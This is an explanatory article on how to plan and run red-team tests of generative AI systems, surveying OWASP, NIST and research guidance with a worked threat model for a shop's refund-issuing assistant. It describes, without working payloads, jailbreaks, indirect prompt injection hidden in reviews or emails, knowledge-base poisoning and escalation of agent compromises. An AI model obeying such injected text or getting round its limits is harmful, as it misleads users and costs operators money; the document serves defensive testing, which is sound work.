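# What a generative AI red-teaming guide should cover: methodology, best practices, metrics, datasets and tools

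## What red teaming of generative AI is and what a guide to it contains

Generative AI red teaming is the practice of trying to make a generative AI system fail, to find and fix its weaknesses. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or code in response to input. The testers may be the developer's own staff, outside specialists or members of the public. They may test a model alone or a whole product with its data, tools and users. A red-teaming guide explains how to plan such a test, what to try, how to judge the results and how to report them. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software risks, published such a guide in January 2025 and a manual in October 2026.

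### The systems and the attacks on them

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Its output is partly random, so it can answer a question well once and badly the next time, and a single passed test proves little. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) uses the abbreviation LLM (large language model) for any model that takes in text, images or other data and generates new content, because the similarities between these models matter more to a tester than the differences.

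Most people use models through products. Suppose a shop puts an assistant on its website. The shop writes standing instructions for the model, called a system prompt, that customers never see. It adds retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents, such as the returns policy, for the model to base its answers on. It also adds guardrails, which are controls around the model, such as a filter that blocks card numbers in its output. If the model can choose and carry out actions through tools, such as issuing refunds, the assistant is an agent.

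A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its training or rules forbid, often by framing the request as role-play or a hypothetical. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input to make the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. The attacker can type the text directly or hide it in a document, web page or tool output that the system will read later. OWASP's overview page, *AI Red Teaming*, calls the second method indirect injection. In the shop's case, a jailbreak might produce insults, while an injection hidden in a product review might trigger an unapproved refund.

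### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team stood in for the Soviet Union. After the intelligence failures that preceded the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon set up formal red teams with the wider brief of challenging its own side's assumptions.

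Computer security adopted red teaming in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators play attackers against classified systems. A modern cyber red team may break into a network, trick employees into giving up passwords or walk into a building, and it checks whether the defenders notice.

AI developers borrowed the term from there. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes a growing number of industry labs with dedicated red teams, but says best practices were still in their early stages. OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). In August 2023, thousands of people at the hacker conference DEF CON signed up to attack eight language models in a competition that the White House co-hosted. The challenges included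 getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem and to reveal a fake credit card number, according to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

Two months later, President Biden's executive order on AI officially defined AI red-teaming as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and together with the developers. A second sentence added that dedicated teams using "adversarial methods" most often do the work. The government has since rescinded the order, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) reports. *Artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), still repeats the first sentence word for word but omits the one about adversarial methods.

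### The complaint that the term had no agreed meaning

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examines what people do when they say they are red teaming. It reviews 104 research papers and the public reports of six exercises: the DEF CON contest and tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude.

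The six exercises had little in common. Some organisations ran a single round, while others used early results to choose later targets. One exercise looked for national security risks, but more often the goal was to find "harmful" behaviour in general. Crowdsourced testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to focus on whatever was easiest to trigger. Two developers, by contrast, reported six to seven months of red teaming before release. Only half of the exercises led to public examples of the bad behaviour. All six found problems, and no developer decided against releasing the model.

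The research papers varied just as much. In 20, people attacked by hand, and in 42 they used AI to write attacks or spot errors. Another 14 used algorithms that keep altering a prompt until the model fails, and 28 targeted a particular part or weakness of the system, such as its training data or its poor handling of less common languages. Some researchers assumed an attacker who can only type prompts, while others assumed one who can tamper with training.

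In all six cases that Feffer and colleagues examined, red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their charge of theatre was against using a vague term as a catch-all answer to regulators' worries, rather than against red teaming itself. They offered organisers a bank of questions instead of a definition. Before an exercise starts, organisers should be able to say which version of the system they are testing, which threat they have in mind and what would count as success. Later questions cover the testers' access and resources, who will see the report and who is responsible for the fix. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small because companies disclose only some of what they do.

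Since then, OWASP and NIST have each written a definition. NIST (2025) also published a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, with a glossary meant to give the field a common language. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) sets out a methodology in eight phases, from planning to remediation. The international standards bodies are slower. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* (2025) is a project for a technical specification on red teaming, and its scope begins with definitions and terminology. It was registered in April 2025, and *Artificial intelligence* (2025), from the German standards institute DIN, lists it as a project with a planned document number.

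Red-teaming practice has converged less than the documents that define it. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts manual exercises by what the participants did, who they were and how many took part. Participants wrote attacks in some exercises and evaluated outputs in others. They included professional red teamers, doctors and other domain experts, and crowdworkers, and their numbers ranged from under a hundred to over a thousand. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) criticises current work for tending to focus on risks that are easy to measure, that matter for compliance or that have already caused public controversy. An organisation can now say which definition its exercise follows, but two exercises may not follow the same one.

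### How wide a definition should be

OWASP's broad 2025 definition describes red teaming as "a structured methodology combining human expertise with automation and AI tools" that aims to uncover gaps in user safety, operator security, the trust of users and partners, and performance. Testers examine the model and all the application layers connected to it. The definition does not mention an attacker, but the same guide's quick-start page describes red teaming as simulating adversarial behaviour and thinking like an attacker. The two descriptions don't quite match, since the full definition also covers trust problems that arise without a simulated adversary, such as an assistant inventing a returns policy for a polite customer.

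NIST's entry is broader still, covering any structured search for flaws in any AI system, generative or otherwise. Majumdar and colleagues go further, treating red teaming as a critical-thinking exercise that runs through seven stages of a system's life, from inception to retirement, and may begin by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. This is closer to what the Pentagon wanted after 2001 than most AI red teaming is, but a guide based on it would also have to cover business strategy and project approval. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026) suggests a cleaner arrangement, using "AI red teaming" for a model's outputs and misuse, "governance red teaming" for oversight and controls, and "strategic assumption stress testing" for the beliefs behind an AI strategy.

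The narrower view comes partly from the 2024 critics, three of whom co-wrote *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that supplies the definition they had found missing. It defines red teaming as simulating an adversary's attacks in a realistic setting so that defenders can learn how to defend. Because emulating the adversary is the defining feature, the paper treats AI red teaming as a specialised form of cyber red teaming.

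They argue that because a chatbot or an agent is a model inside many layers of ordinary software, an attacker will target whichever part is weakest. A team that tests only the model, or only the software, is therefore not imitating a real attacker. Yet AI and cyber red teaming barely overlap. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported the earlier stages of a normal engagement, such as agreeing terms with the host organisation or scanning for vulnerabilities.

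They add that cybersecurity already has much of what AI red teams lack, including written rules of engagement, profiles of real attackers, well-maintained tools and coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the affected parties before the public. In their example of what happens without coordinated disclosure, researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

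Some people object that AI is different in kind from other software. Its failures can be hard to predict or explain, and many have no known fix, whereas a programmer can often repair ordinary software with a small change to the code. These critics want separate disclosure centres and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) for AI, and they fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a young field. Sinha and colleagues reply that cybersecurity has expanded to cover the internet and cloud computing, and that it also deals with flaws nobody can fully patch, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors.

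This seems right for an agent with access to email and payments, and others have reached a similar view. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for red-teaming specifications matched to the strength of the attacker, up to a well-funded state, and for elite teams with expertise in both conventional security and AI. The argument is weaker for harms without an attacker, such as a chatbot that makes a distressed user worse. Sinha and colleagues include such harms and advise bringing in psychologists or sociologists, but adversary emulation gives these experts little guidance on what to try. The evidence is also limited to a literature review, which shows what teams publish. The paper reports no test of whether a merged team finds more than two separate ones.

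A general-purpose guide should probably cover the same wide range of failures as OWASP but apply a stricter test of intent. The tester must be trying to cause a failure, but does not have to pose as a criminal.

### Neighbouring activities and three borderline cases

Penetration testing is the practice closest to red teaming. *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation Guidelines Initiative* (Sankar and Dunn, 2024), the proposal that began OWASP's work on the subject, describes penetration testing as an attempt to find as many vulnerabilities as possible within a set scope, often with the client's IT team aware and helping. A conventional red team picks an objective, works by stealth and tests whether the organisation detects and responds. By that standard, much AI red teaming looks more like penetration testing, since the testers often work openly with the developer.

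Benchmarking differs in what stays fixed. A benchmark is a dataset together with a fixed procedure and scoring rule, so that every system faces the same test, while a red teamer changes the attack in response to what the system does. This line has blurred. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, people traditionally used red teaming to learn what kinds of weakness a system had, and now increasingly use it to produce numbers for comparing systems. The usual number is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. (What that number measures is a harder question than it looks.)

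An auditor checks a system or an organisation against a stated standard. Feffer and colleagues repeat a warning from older security writing that a red-team exercise "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about possible vulnerabilities. A red team deliberately tries to make a system fail, usually before launch, while production monitoring tracks what real users and attackers do afterwards. Majumdar and colleagues argue that an organisation needs both, because testing before release cannot anticipate everything.

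Three cases show where the boundaries give way.

Definitions of red teaming differ on whether it includes a company running the same 500 prompts against every new version of its chatbot. NIST's wording would include this, since the effort is structured and looks for flaws. Sinha and colleagues' definition would include it only if the prompts are modeled on a realistic attacker. It seems sensible to call writing the prompts to break the chatbot red teaming and rerunning them benchmarking. Sankar and Dunn expect red teamers to reuse such suites as a baseline and then examine how the particular application behaves.

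In the second case, a team checks a medical assistant for false statements, with no attacker involved. OWASP counts false statements among the risks that red teaming addresses, but Sankar and Dunn, in their 2024 proposal, classed this work as "evaluations", separate from adversarial attacks. The distinction depends mostly on the team's intent. Sampling ordinary patients' questions to estimate an error rate is evaluation, while looking for the questions most likely to mislead the assistant is red teaming, even though every question is innocent. Either way, the team has to decide what counts as a failure in that product because, as Sankar and Dunn note, invention is a fault in some applications but essential in creative ones such as drug discovery.

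Finally, suppose a virologist spends a month exploring a new model without a script. Most people would call this red teaming, but it can lack the structure that both OWASP and NIST ask for. Feffer and colleagues found that some early work called red teaming was open-ended experimentation to learn what a model could do. They also saw a reason to give experts some freedom, since detailed instructions can steer them towards problems the organisers already had in mind. The virologist's work counts as red teaming if it looks for ways the model could cause harm, and it becomes useful to others if the notes record the version tested, the imagined attacker and what counted as a failure.

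### What a guide can hold, and who needs it

People use "guide" for documents with very different purposes. Sankar and Dunn matched the planned contents of OWASP's work to readers, and the table below builds on their work. LLMOps engineers keep language models running in production.

| Kind of content | What it is | Example | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | A rule about what people should do or avoid | Agree the scope in writing before testing | Regulators, heads of security, AI and technology, security architects |
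| Methodology | An ordered procedure for a whole exercise, with inputs, steps and outputs | A sequence from planning to retesting | Whoever runs or commissions the exercise |
| Technique | A single way of testing or attacking | Hiding instructions in a document that the system will retrieve | Red teamers |
| Best practice | Advice generalised from experience, whether or not anyone has tested it | Put AI engineers and security staff on the same team | LLMOps security engineers |
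| Metric | A quantity with a rule for calculating it | Attack success rate | Developers, LLMOps security engineers |
| Dataset | A stored collection of test inputs, often with labels | A file of harmful requests sorted by topic | Developers, LLMOps security engineers |
| Benchmark | A dataset with a fixed procedure and scoring rule, for comparing systems | The same file, with set model settings and one judge | Developers, LLMOps security engineers |
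| Prompt bank | A maintained store of test prompts that testers select from, adapt and add to | The same prompts, with new variants after each exercise | Developers, LLMOps security engineers |
| Tool | Software that generates attacks, runs tests or scores results | A program that sends prompts and logs the replies | Developers, LLMOps security engineers |

The readers for methodology and technique are inferred, because Sankar and Dunn gave neither its own row in their table. The table also omitted red teamers, which OWASP corrected in 2025 by naming red-team practitioners among the guide's intended readers. The proposal also included a short "top-line guide" for security architects and heads of security who were new to the subject.

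Some of these kinds are easy to confuse. A head of security can check whether staff followed a guideline, but a best practice is only as reliable as the experience behind it, and a guide that puts both in the same list hides this difference. The file of harmful requests in the table serves as a dataset, a benchmark and a prompt bank, and each use requires different maintenance. A benchmark has to stay the same so that scores can be compared from year to year, while a prompt bank needs new prompts because developers fix the failures that the old ones exposed.

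The January 2025 guide included nearly all of this in one document: a quick start, threat modelling, a blueprint with checklists, techniques, best practices, and appendices for metrics, tools and datasets. In its announcement, OWASP suggested that newcomers begin with the quick start and then turn to the threats most relevant to their product, such as prompt injection for a public chatbot or data leakage for a system that handles sensitive material. By October 2026, OWASP was publishing its survey of red-teaming products and its criteria for choosing a vendor separately from the guide.

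## Which systems, risks and attackers to test

"Test the AI" is too broad a task to finish, so a red team has to decide which parts of the product to attack, whose losses to consider, which attackers to imitate and what to leave out. The checklists in OWASP's 2025 guide contain more than 200 items, and each organisation has to pick the ones that suit it. OWASP suggests starting with applications that handle sensitive data or guide high-stakes decisions, and looking at what actions the model can take. A summariser and an agent need different tests even if they use the same model.

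### Four layers and three aims

OWASP splits a product into four layers. The model layer covers the model on its own, including its origin and training data. Testers check this layer for bias, abusive output and jailbreaks. For example, a model fails if it treats complaints in non-standard English as less credible than the same complaints in standard English.

The implementation layer consists of the system prompt, filters and retrieval documents that the developer has put around the model. A filter that blocks insults in English but lets them through in Turkish is a failure at this layer.

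The system layer is the rest of the software, including databases and the servers that host the model. OWASP's example is a set of attacks on Microsoft's Copilot assistants, shown at the Black Hat security conference in 2024. Most of them exploited loose search permissions, rather than weaknesses in the model itself, to reach sensitive data.

The runtime layer is the product in daily use, with people and other systems relying on it. If an employee approves every refund an AI assistant recommends because it is nearly always right, the failure is at this layer, even though the software works as designed.

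The layers overlap. Limits on how many requests a user can send appear in the checklists for three of the four layers, and jailbreaks appear in two, so the scheme is more useful for reminding testers where to look than for classifying what they find. It also helps a team avoid reporting a model's weakness as if it were the product's. OWASP advises testers to check whether a failure they found in the model alone also occurs in the finished system, where a filter may stop it.

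OWASP judges harm against three aims from its definition of red teaming: operator security, user safety and trust. An unapproved refund costs the operator money, a malicious link in a reply can hurt a user, and an invented returns policy damages trust. These aims can conflict. For example, an assistant that refuses every refund protects the operator's money but doesn't help customers with faulty products.

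### Describing a single weakness

Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024 and needed one format for very different problems. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) sets out a five-component scheme and illustrates it with an assistant that summarises a user's email.

- The system is the model or application under test, in this case the email assistant.
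- The actor is the person whom the testers imitate. Here it is a scammer, who sends the user an email containing hidden instructions.
- Tactics, techniques and procedures describe the attack. A tactic is a stage, such as gaining access to the model. A technique is a method, in this case indirect prompt injection. A procedure is the list of steps that someone else would need to reproduce the attack. Where possible, the team takes the names of tactics and techniques from two public catalogues kept by the non-profit MITRE, one for conventional attacks and one for attacks on AI.
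- The weakness is whatever makes the attack possible. Language models often fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from the text they are processing.
- The impact is what happens afterwards. The hidden instructions make the assistant show a malicious link, so the impact depends on whether that link steals data or installs malware.

Bullwinkel and colleagues count ordinary users who run into a failure by accident as actors, and the scheme mostly fits these cases. Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant about returning a faulty kettle, and the assistant retrieves last year's policy and replies that it is too late. The system, the actor, the weakness (an outdated document) and the impact (a lost refund) are easy to fill in. There is little to write under tactics because the customer only asked a question, but the entry still records that the failure required no attack.

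One of Microsoft's cases shows a gap in OWASP's three aims. The testers jailbroke a language model and connected it to software that converts speech to text and back, to see whether it could run a phone scam from start to finish. The scam's victim would be neither the model's operator nor its user, so a team that worked only from the three aims could miss the harm to that person. OWASP discusses harm to society, such as propaganda, elsewhere in its guide.

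Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting with the impact and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it, because a team that starts with attack methods can spend days on something harmless. They also suggest looking at what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model that can't read encoded text is probably not worth attacking with encoded instructions. A model carries far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing.

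### A threat model for a shop's assistant

Planning a test of the shop's assistant requires a few more details. Customers log in and type questions. The assistant searches the shop's policy documents and product reviews, and looks up the customer's orders. It can refund up to $100 on its own, but an employee must approve anything larger. The shop rents the model from an AI company and did none of its training.

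A threat model describes who might cause harm, what they can do, what they want and what they would damage. To write one, OWASP uses four questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement of principles by security practitioners: "What are we working on?", "What can go wrong?", "What are we going to do about it?" and "Did we do a good enough job?" The description of the assistant answers the first question.

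For the second, the shop can begin with four kinds of people. An honest customer wants a correct answer and may get a wrong one. A fraudster wants money, has a real account and can hold as many conversations as it takes. A malicious reviewer never talks to the assistant but can post text that the assistant will later retrieve. A prankster wants a screenshot of the assistant swearing. A conventional security checklist would probably include the fraudster and the reviewer but not the honest customer. OWASP similarly criticizes STRIDE, a widely used list of security threats, for leaving out bias and many other social harms.

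The shop then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and multiplies the two.

| Risk | Actor | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant pays a refund that the policy forbids | Fraudster | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| It reveals another customer's order or address | Fraudster | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| It misstates the returns policy | Honest customer | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| It follows instructions hidden in a review, such as showing customers a malicious link | Reviewer | 2 | 5 | 10 |
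| It swears at a customer | Prankster | 4 | 2 | 8 |

These scores are illustrative guesses that a real shop's staff would debate. Some of the reasoning comes from OWASP's *AI security testing*, a page from the AI Exchange, a separate OWASP project. It advises testers to assume that attackers already know the published attacks, so an attack is likely wherever they can type directly into the system. Refund fraud gets a 5 for this reason. The reviewer faces more obstacles, because the text has to get past the shop's moderators and then appear in the assistant's search results.

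Impact varies with the setting. The same page gives the example of a user persuading a chatbot to quote a price, where the severity depends partly on whether the price would be legally binding. The shop should ask its lawyer whether a misstated returns policy would be binding, and the answer could raise or lower that 3. OWASP also suggests weighing whether an agent's action can be reversed. The shop can absorb a $100 loss but can't undo revealing an address to a stranger.

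Multiplying the scores can push a disaster too far down the list because its likelihood is low. OWASP warns against dismissing rare but severe outcomes just because testers seldom see them. The hidden instructions should therefore stay in the test even though they rank fourth, since one review could reach every customer who asks about a popular product.

The shop leaves several things out:

- Theft of the model and tampering with its training data. The AI company has to test for these, and the shop lacks the access to do it.
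- Instructions for making weapons. The shop's assistant would give a customer little that the AI company's own public chatbot would not.
- The website's login and payment pages, which a yearly penetration test covers. The link between the assistant and the refund service stays in scope, and the testers will send refund requests straight to that service. If the $100 limit exists only in the system prompt, an injection can get around it.
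- Faked phone calls in which the "boss" orders a payment. OWASP's 2025 guide discusses faked audio and video of this kind as a threat, but the target is the shop's staff rather than the assistant.
- A dishonest employee who edits the policy documents.

The last exclusion, insiders, is the hardest to defend. Majumdar and colleagues complain that most AI experts fail to consider insiders, and one edit to the returns policy would change what every customer hears. The shop might still postpone this test, because doing it properly means examining who can edit which documents, which is a separate job for different people, but it shouldn't treat the risk as small.

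The testers have ten working days, two customer accounts and a copy of the product with the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live one. They agree how thoroughly to test each part of the product, then try to cause each of the five failures. At the end they list anything they did not test, because OWASP treats a gap in coverage as a finding.

### What agents add

A chatbot's bad answer usually does damage only after a person acts on it. But the shop's assistant can issue the refund itself, so the testers have to read the payment records as well as the chat. The *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers agents, which are systems that can take actions like this. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, produced it with the OWASP AI Exchange. Huang (2025), its lead author, adds that agents can work over long periods and coordinate with one another.

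The guide sorts the work into twelve categories. OWASP summarised them in an appendix to its January guide, when the longer document was still a draft. The shop examples are additions.

| Category | What the testers want to know | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation and control hijacking | Can someone make the agent use powers it should not have? | A customer obtains a $400 refund without approval |
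| Checker out of the loop | Does the responsible person or system find out when the agent crosses a safety limit? | Nobody receives an alert after 50 refunds in an hour |
| Critical system interaction | Can the agent harm physical equipment or important digital systems? | A malformed refund request corrupts the payment records |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | Can altered or ambiguous instructions change what the agent is trying to do? | "Keep customers happy" becomes a reason to refund everyone |
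| Hallucination exploitation | Can an attacker provoke a false statement that later steps rely on? | The assistant invents a promotion and then pays out on it |
| Impact chain and blast radius | How far does the damage spread from one compromised agent? | The password for refunds also opens the customer database |
| Knowledge base poisoning | Can false material get into the agent's training data or sources? | A forged policy page doubles the return period |
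| Memory and context manipulation | Does information leak between sessions, or do restrictions lapse? | One customer's address appears in another's chat |
| Multi-agent exploitation | Can an attacker abuse the trust between agents? | None yet, since the shop has one agent |
| Resource and service exhaustion | Can someone use up the agent's computing power or budget? | One customer triggers thousands of policy searches |
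| Supply chain and dependency attacks | Can a tampered library or outside service compromise the agent? | An update to the chat software copies messages elsewhere |
| Untraceability | Can staff reconstruct what the agent did and why? | The log shows a refund but not the conversation behind it |

The list is most useful for finding omissions. The shop's five risks don't include missing alerts or poor logs, which hurt nobody directly but could let a fraudster continue for weeks. The shop could easily add one test of each, for instance by making a burst of refunds and seeing whether anyone notices.

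The list is less useful for setting priorities. It grew out of a catalogue of threats that Huang and other practitioners had compiled, so it reflects what experts expected to go wrong, and the twelve headings don't show which problems are common. The categories also overlap. For example, a forged policy page with an instruction to approve all refunds counts as a poisoned knowledge base, a manipulated goal and possibly a hijacked authorisation.

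OWASP's testing page divides agents differently, into reasoning, tools, infrastructure and communication between agents. It divides systems that use retrieval into five layers, from document intake to the final output. OWASP alone therefore offers at least three ways to divide the shop's assistant. A team can use any of them, as long as the scope names actual parts, such as the refund service or the review database.

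The page also recommends additions to the scope for agents. Testers should first confirm that each control works in normal conditions, because otherwise they can't tell whether an attack defeated it or it never worked. They should run long conversations as well as single messages, since a restriction that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth. They should also test the people who approve the agent's actions. The employee who reviews large refunds may start approving them without proper checks after the fortieth request of the day, or when a message sounds urgent.

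### Checking expert opinion against incidents

The accuracy of the shop's ranking depends on how well its staff know what goes wrong. Earlier editions of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of the main security risks in products built on language models, had the same problem because they relied on practitioners' judgement. For the August edition, OWASP (2026) also used records of real incidents.

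ReversingLabs, a software-security company, describes the method, drawing on the document and on Steve Wilson, who co-founded the OWASP project behind it. The project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Using classifiers it built, it found that 6,639 of the records, about 86%, had enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one quarter. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from another security company, gives the same weights. OWASP (2026) confirms in its own announcement that it tested expert opinion against thousands of incidents, but does not give the weights.

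Suppose each risk had one score out of 100 from the vote and another from the incidents. A risk that scored 90 in the vote and 10 in the incidents would end up at 70, while one that scored 30 and 90 would end up at 45. The vote usually outweighs the incidents, as the project's leaders intended. They wanted a wide gap between belief and evidence to change an entry's rank, without letting one noisy year of data override practitioners' judgment.

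The vote and the incident record differed widely on prompt injection and misinformation. Voters ranked prompt injection first, and it kept that place, although on incidents alone it would have missed the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Misinformation was near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and it rose from ninth place to seventh. The two sources agreed about excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, and it rose from sixth to third.

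OWASP explains the first gap by saying that teams work hard to stop injection, so few successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if injection seldom caused serious harm, or if victims failed to recognise it or kept quiet. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how often attackers try and how often they succeed, and a database of reported incidents doesn't contain the failed attempts. Keeping injection at number one is therefore a judgement by practitioners. It may well be right, since models still have no reliable way to separate instructions from data.

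If practitioners in general underrate the risk of false answers, as the misinformation result suggests, the shop's staff may have done so too. Raising the likelihood of a misstated policy from 4 to 5 would increase its score to 15, the same as for the leak of another customer's address. The shop could check which rating is right by reading a few hundred real conversations.

A general list can't do much more than that for a particular product. Supply-chain risks come fourth in the 2026 edition, but a shop that rents its model and uses one well-known chat package might reasonably rank them lower. Invicti explains that the list treats the model as a component inside an application, while a separate OWASP list from December 2025 covers models that act through tools and carry memory between sessions. The shop's assistant answers questions and pays refunds, so its owner needs both lists.

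### How broad the scope should be

People disagree about how narrow a red team's scope should be. Huang's agent guide takes a narrow scope. It explains how to find weaknesses and leaves threat modelling, risk ranking, repairs and most conventional software testing to other documents. It also leaves out wider ethical and social questions. OWASP's testing page also focuses mainly on security but acknowledges that red teaming can go further.

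A narrow scope is useful mainly because it gives testers questions they can answer. For example, they can check the payment records to see whether a customer got more than $100 without approval, and repeat the test after a repair. A broad question such as "Is this assistant good for our customers?" gives them no obvious point at which to stop. A narrow scope also makes it easier to hire people with the right skills.

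Majumdar and colleagues argue that most AI red teaming concentrates on the model and misses harms that arise when it interacts with users, institutions and the outside world. They want "micro-level" tests of the model alongside "macro-level" red teaming throughout the system's life. The red team would ask whether the system serves the interests of the people it affects and whether it could work against them. At the start, it would also ask the project's backers to state what the system must never do.

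For example, suppose the shop's management closes its phone line on the day the assistant goes live. The assistant answers every question correctly, leaks nothing and pays no improper refunds, so it passes all five tests. But customers who struggle to explain a problem in writing give up on money the shop owes them. No prompt would reveal this failure, because it came from the decision to close the phone line.

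The 2026 incident data gives some support to broader red teaming, since an assistant can misinform people without any attacker. But a tester can find false answers by asking ordinary questions, so the data supports imitating honest customers as well as criminals more strongly than it supports having the red team review management decisions. Majumdar and colleagues base their case on systems theory and experience in cybersecurity. Comparing what narrow and broad exercises find in the same product would be more persuasive.

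The two sides may disagree more about who should look for harms, and when, than about which harms matter. The broad questions are most useful at the design stage, when plans are still easy to change, and they need people with the authority to keep a phone line open. Penetration testers who arrive two weeks before launch lack that authority and come too late to change the design easily, but they are well placed to test whether the refund limit holds.

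A narrow scope becomes dangerous when everyone assumes that somebody else is covering the rest. Huang can refer readers to other documents on risk and repairs because the guide is mainly for specialist teams in organisations with other departments. A small organisation may have nobody to read those documents, so its scope should name a person responsible for each exclusion. For the phone line, that person is more likely to be the head of customer service than anyone on the red team.

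## The steps of a red-team exercise

After the shop sets its scope, its testers still have to decide what to do first, how to do it and when to stop. A methodology settles these questions in advance and specifies the inputs and outputs of each step, so that a second team could repeat the exercise. A list of techniques gives testers things to try but leaves these questions to their judgment.

OWASP announced its 2025 guide as a "structured, risk-based methodology", but a note that appears twice in the guide describes the contents as "a concise list of techniques rather than fully fleshed-out methodologies".

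### A checklist and a procedure for the same test

In its guide's checklist on retrieval, OWASP tells testers to try poisoning the document database, manipulating embeddings (the strings of numbers that let software compare texts by meaning), polluting the search, manipulating its results and poisoning its cache. A tester who plants one false returns policy could tick at least three of these items. The checklist doesn't specify where to plant the policy, how many questions to ask afterwards or what would count as a failure.

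OWASP's AI security testing page describes the same attack as a procedure. The tester puts a test instruction in a document and submits it through the product's normal intake, rather than pasting it into a prompt. The tester then checks that a search finds the document, and only after that checks whether the model obeys the instruction. If the search didn't return the document, a tester who skipped the search check would wrongly record a pass, even though the model never received the instruction.

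The 2025 guide contains sequences, including eight steps for beginners and a list of eleven activities, but it mostly doesn't explain what each step should produce for the next. For example, OWASP promises potential results for each of its four areas of testing, but gives example results and a list of deliverables only for the model area. It describes the other three briefly.

OWASP expected the lists to be enough for many organisations. They probably are for an experienced team, which already has its own order of work. Because first-time teams lack one, two of them could work through the same checklist and run quite different tests.

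### The eight phases of the 2026 manual

OWASP's manual is meant to fill this gap. The draft was open for public comment in July 2026, according to NeuralTrust (2026), an AI-security company that contributed to it. The comment period appears to be over, since OWASP published Version 1.0 on October 20 and the download page has no call for comments.

OWASP names the eight phases on that page. NeuralTrust explains each one, but its explanation dates from the July draft, so some details may have changed. Several of the inputs and outputs below are inferred from the order of the work.

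1. Planning and scoping starts from a threat model and a reason for testing. The team sets objectives, finds people with the right mix of skills and agrees the rules of engagement. It ends with a written scope and permission to begin.
2. In reconnaissance and fingerprinting, the testers use that permission to study the target's design, behaviour and defences. They might work out which family of models it uses from the way it refuses unsafe requests. The output is a profile of the target.
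3. Surface mapping turns the profile into a map of every point where someone can reach or influence the system. The testers mark the guardrails, the flows of data and the trust boundaries, which are the places where material from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part. They then lay catalogues of known threats over the map to produce a test plan.
4. Exploitation is the attack itself. The plan may call for prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoned training data or retrieval documents, attempts to copy the model, or attacks hidden in images, audio or code. The manual groups these by the harm they aim at. The testers finish with a log of what they tried and what happened.
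5. Persistence and escalation takes the attacks that worked and tries to extend them. The testers find out whether a compromise can outlast a single chat by corrupting an agent's memory or tools, and whether it can push the system into restricted actions. This tells them how long each weakness lasts and how far it reaches.
6. For post-exploitation and impact, the team steps back from attacking to work out the consequences. It establishes what data leaked and how far the damage could spread, then rates every finding on one severity scale.
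7. Evaluation and reporting begins with the rated findings and the attack log. The team calculates scores that other people can reproduce and writes up the results for executives, engineers and compliance staff.
8. Post-engagement and remediation pairs each confirmed exploit with a way of detecting it, such as a new monitoring rule. Successful attacks also become regression tests, which run automatically when developers change the software, so an old weakness is less likely to return unnoticed.

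Most of these steps are familiar from penetration testing. The first three phases add the early stages that Sinha and colleagues found missing from AI red teaming.

Because of the same origins, the manual fits harms without an attacker slightly awkwardly. A customer with a faulty kettle, for example, does no reconnaissance and isn't trying to escalate anything. When testing for such harms, a team can reasonably reduce phases two and five to a few questions about who uses the product and how long a wrong answer would keep circulating.

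The phases will also be less orderly in practice than they look on paper. An attack that unexpectedly works may reveal a tool missing from the map, and the testers then have to return to phase three. NeuralTrust mainly argues that the manual saves organisations from having to invent an approach from scratch. It offers no evidence that teams who follow the eight phases find more problems.

### How other procedures divide the work

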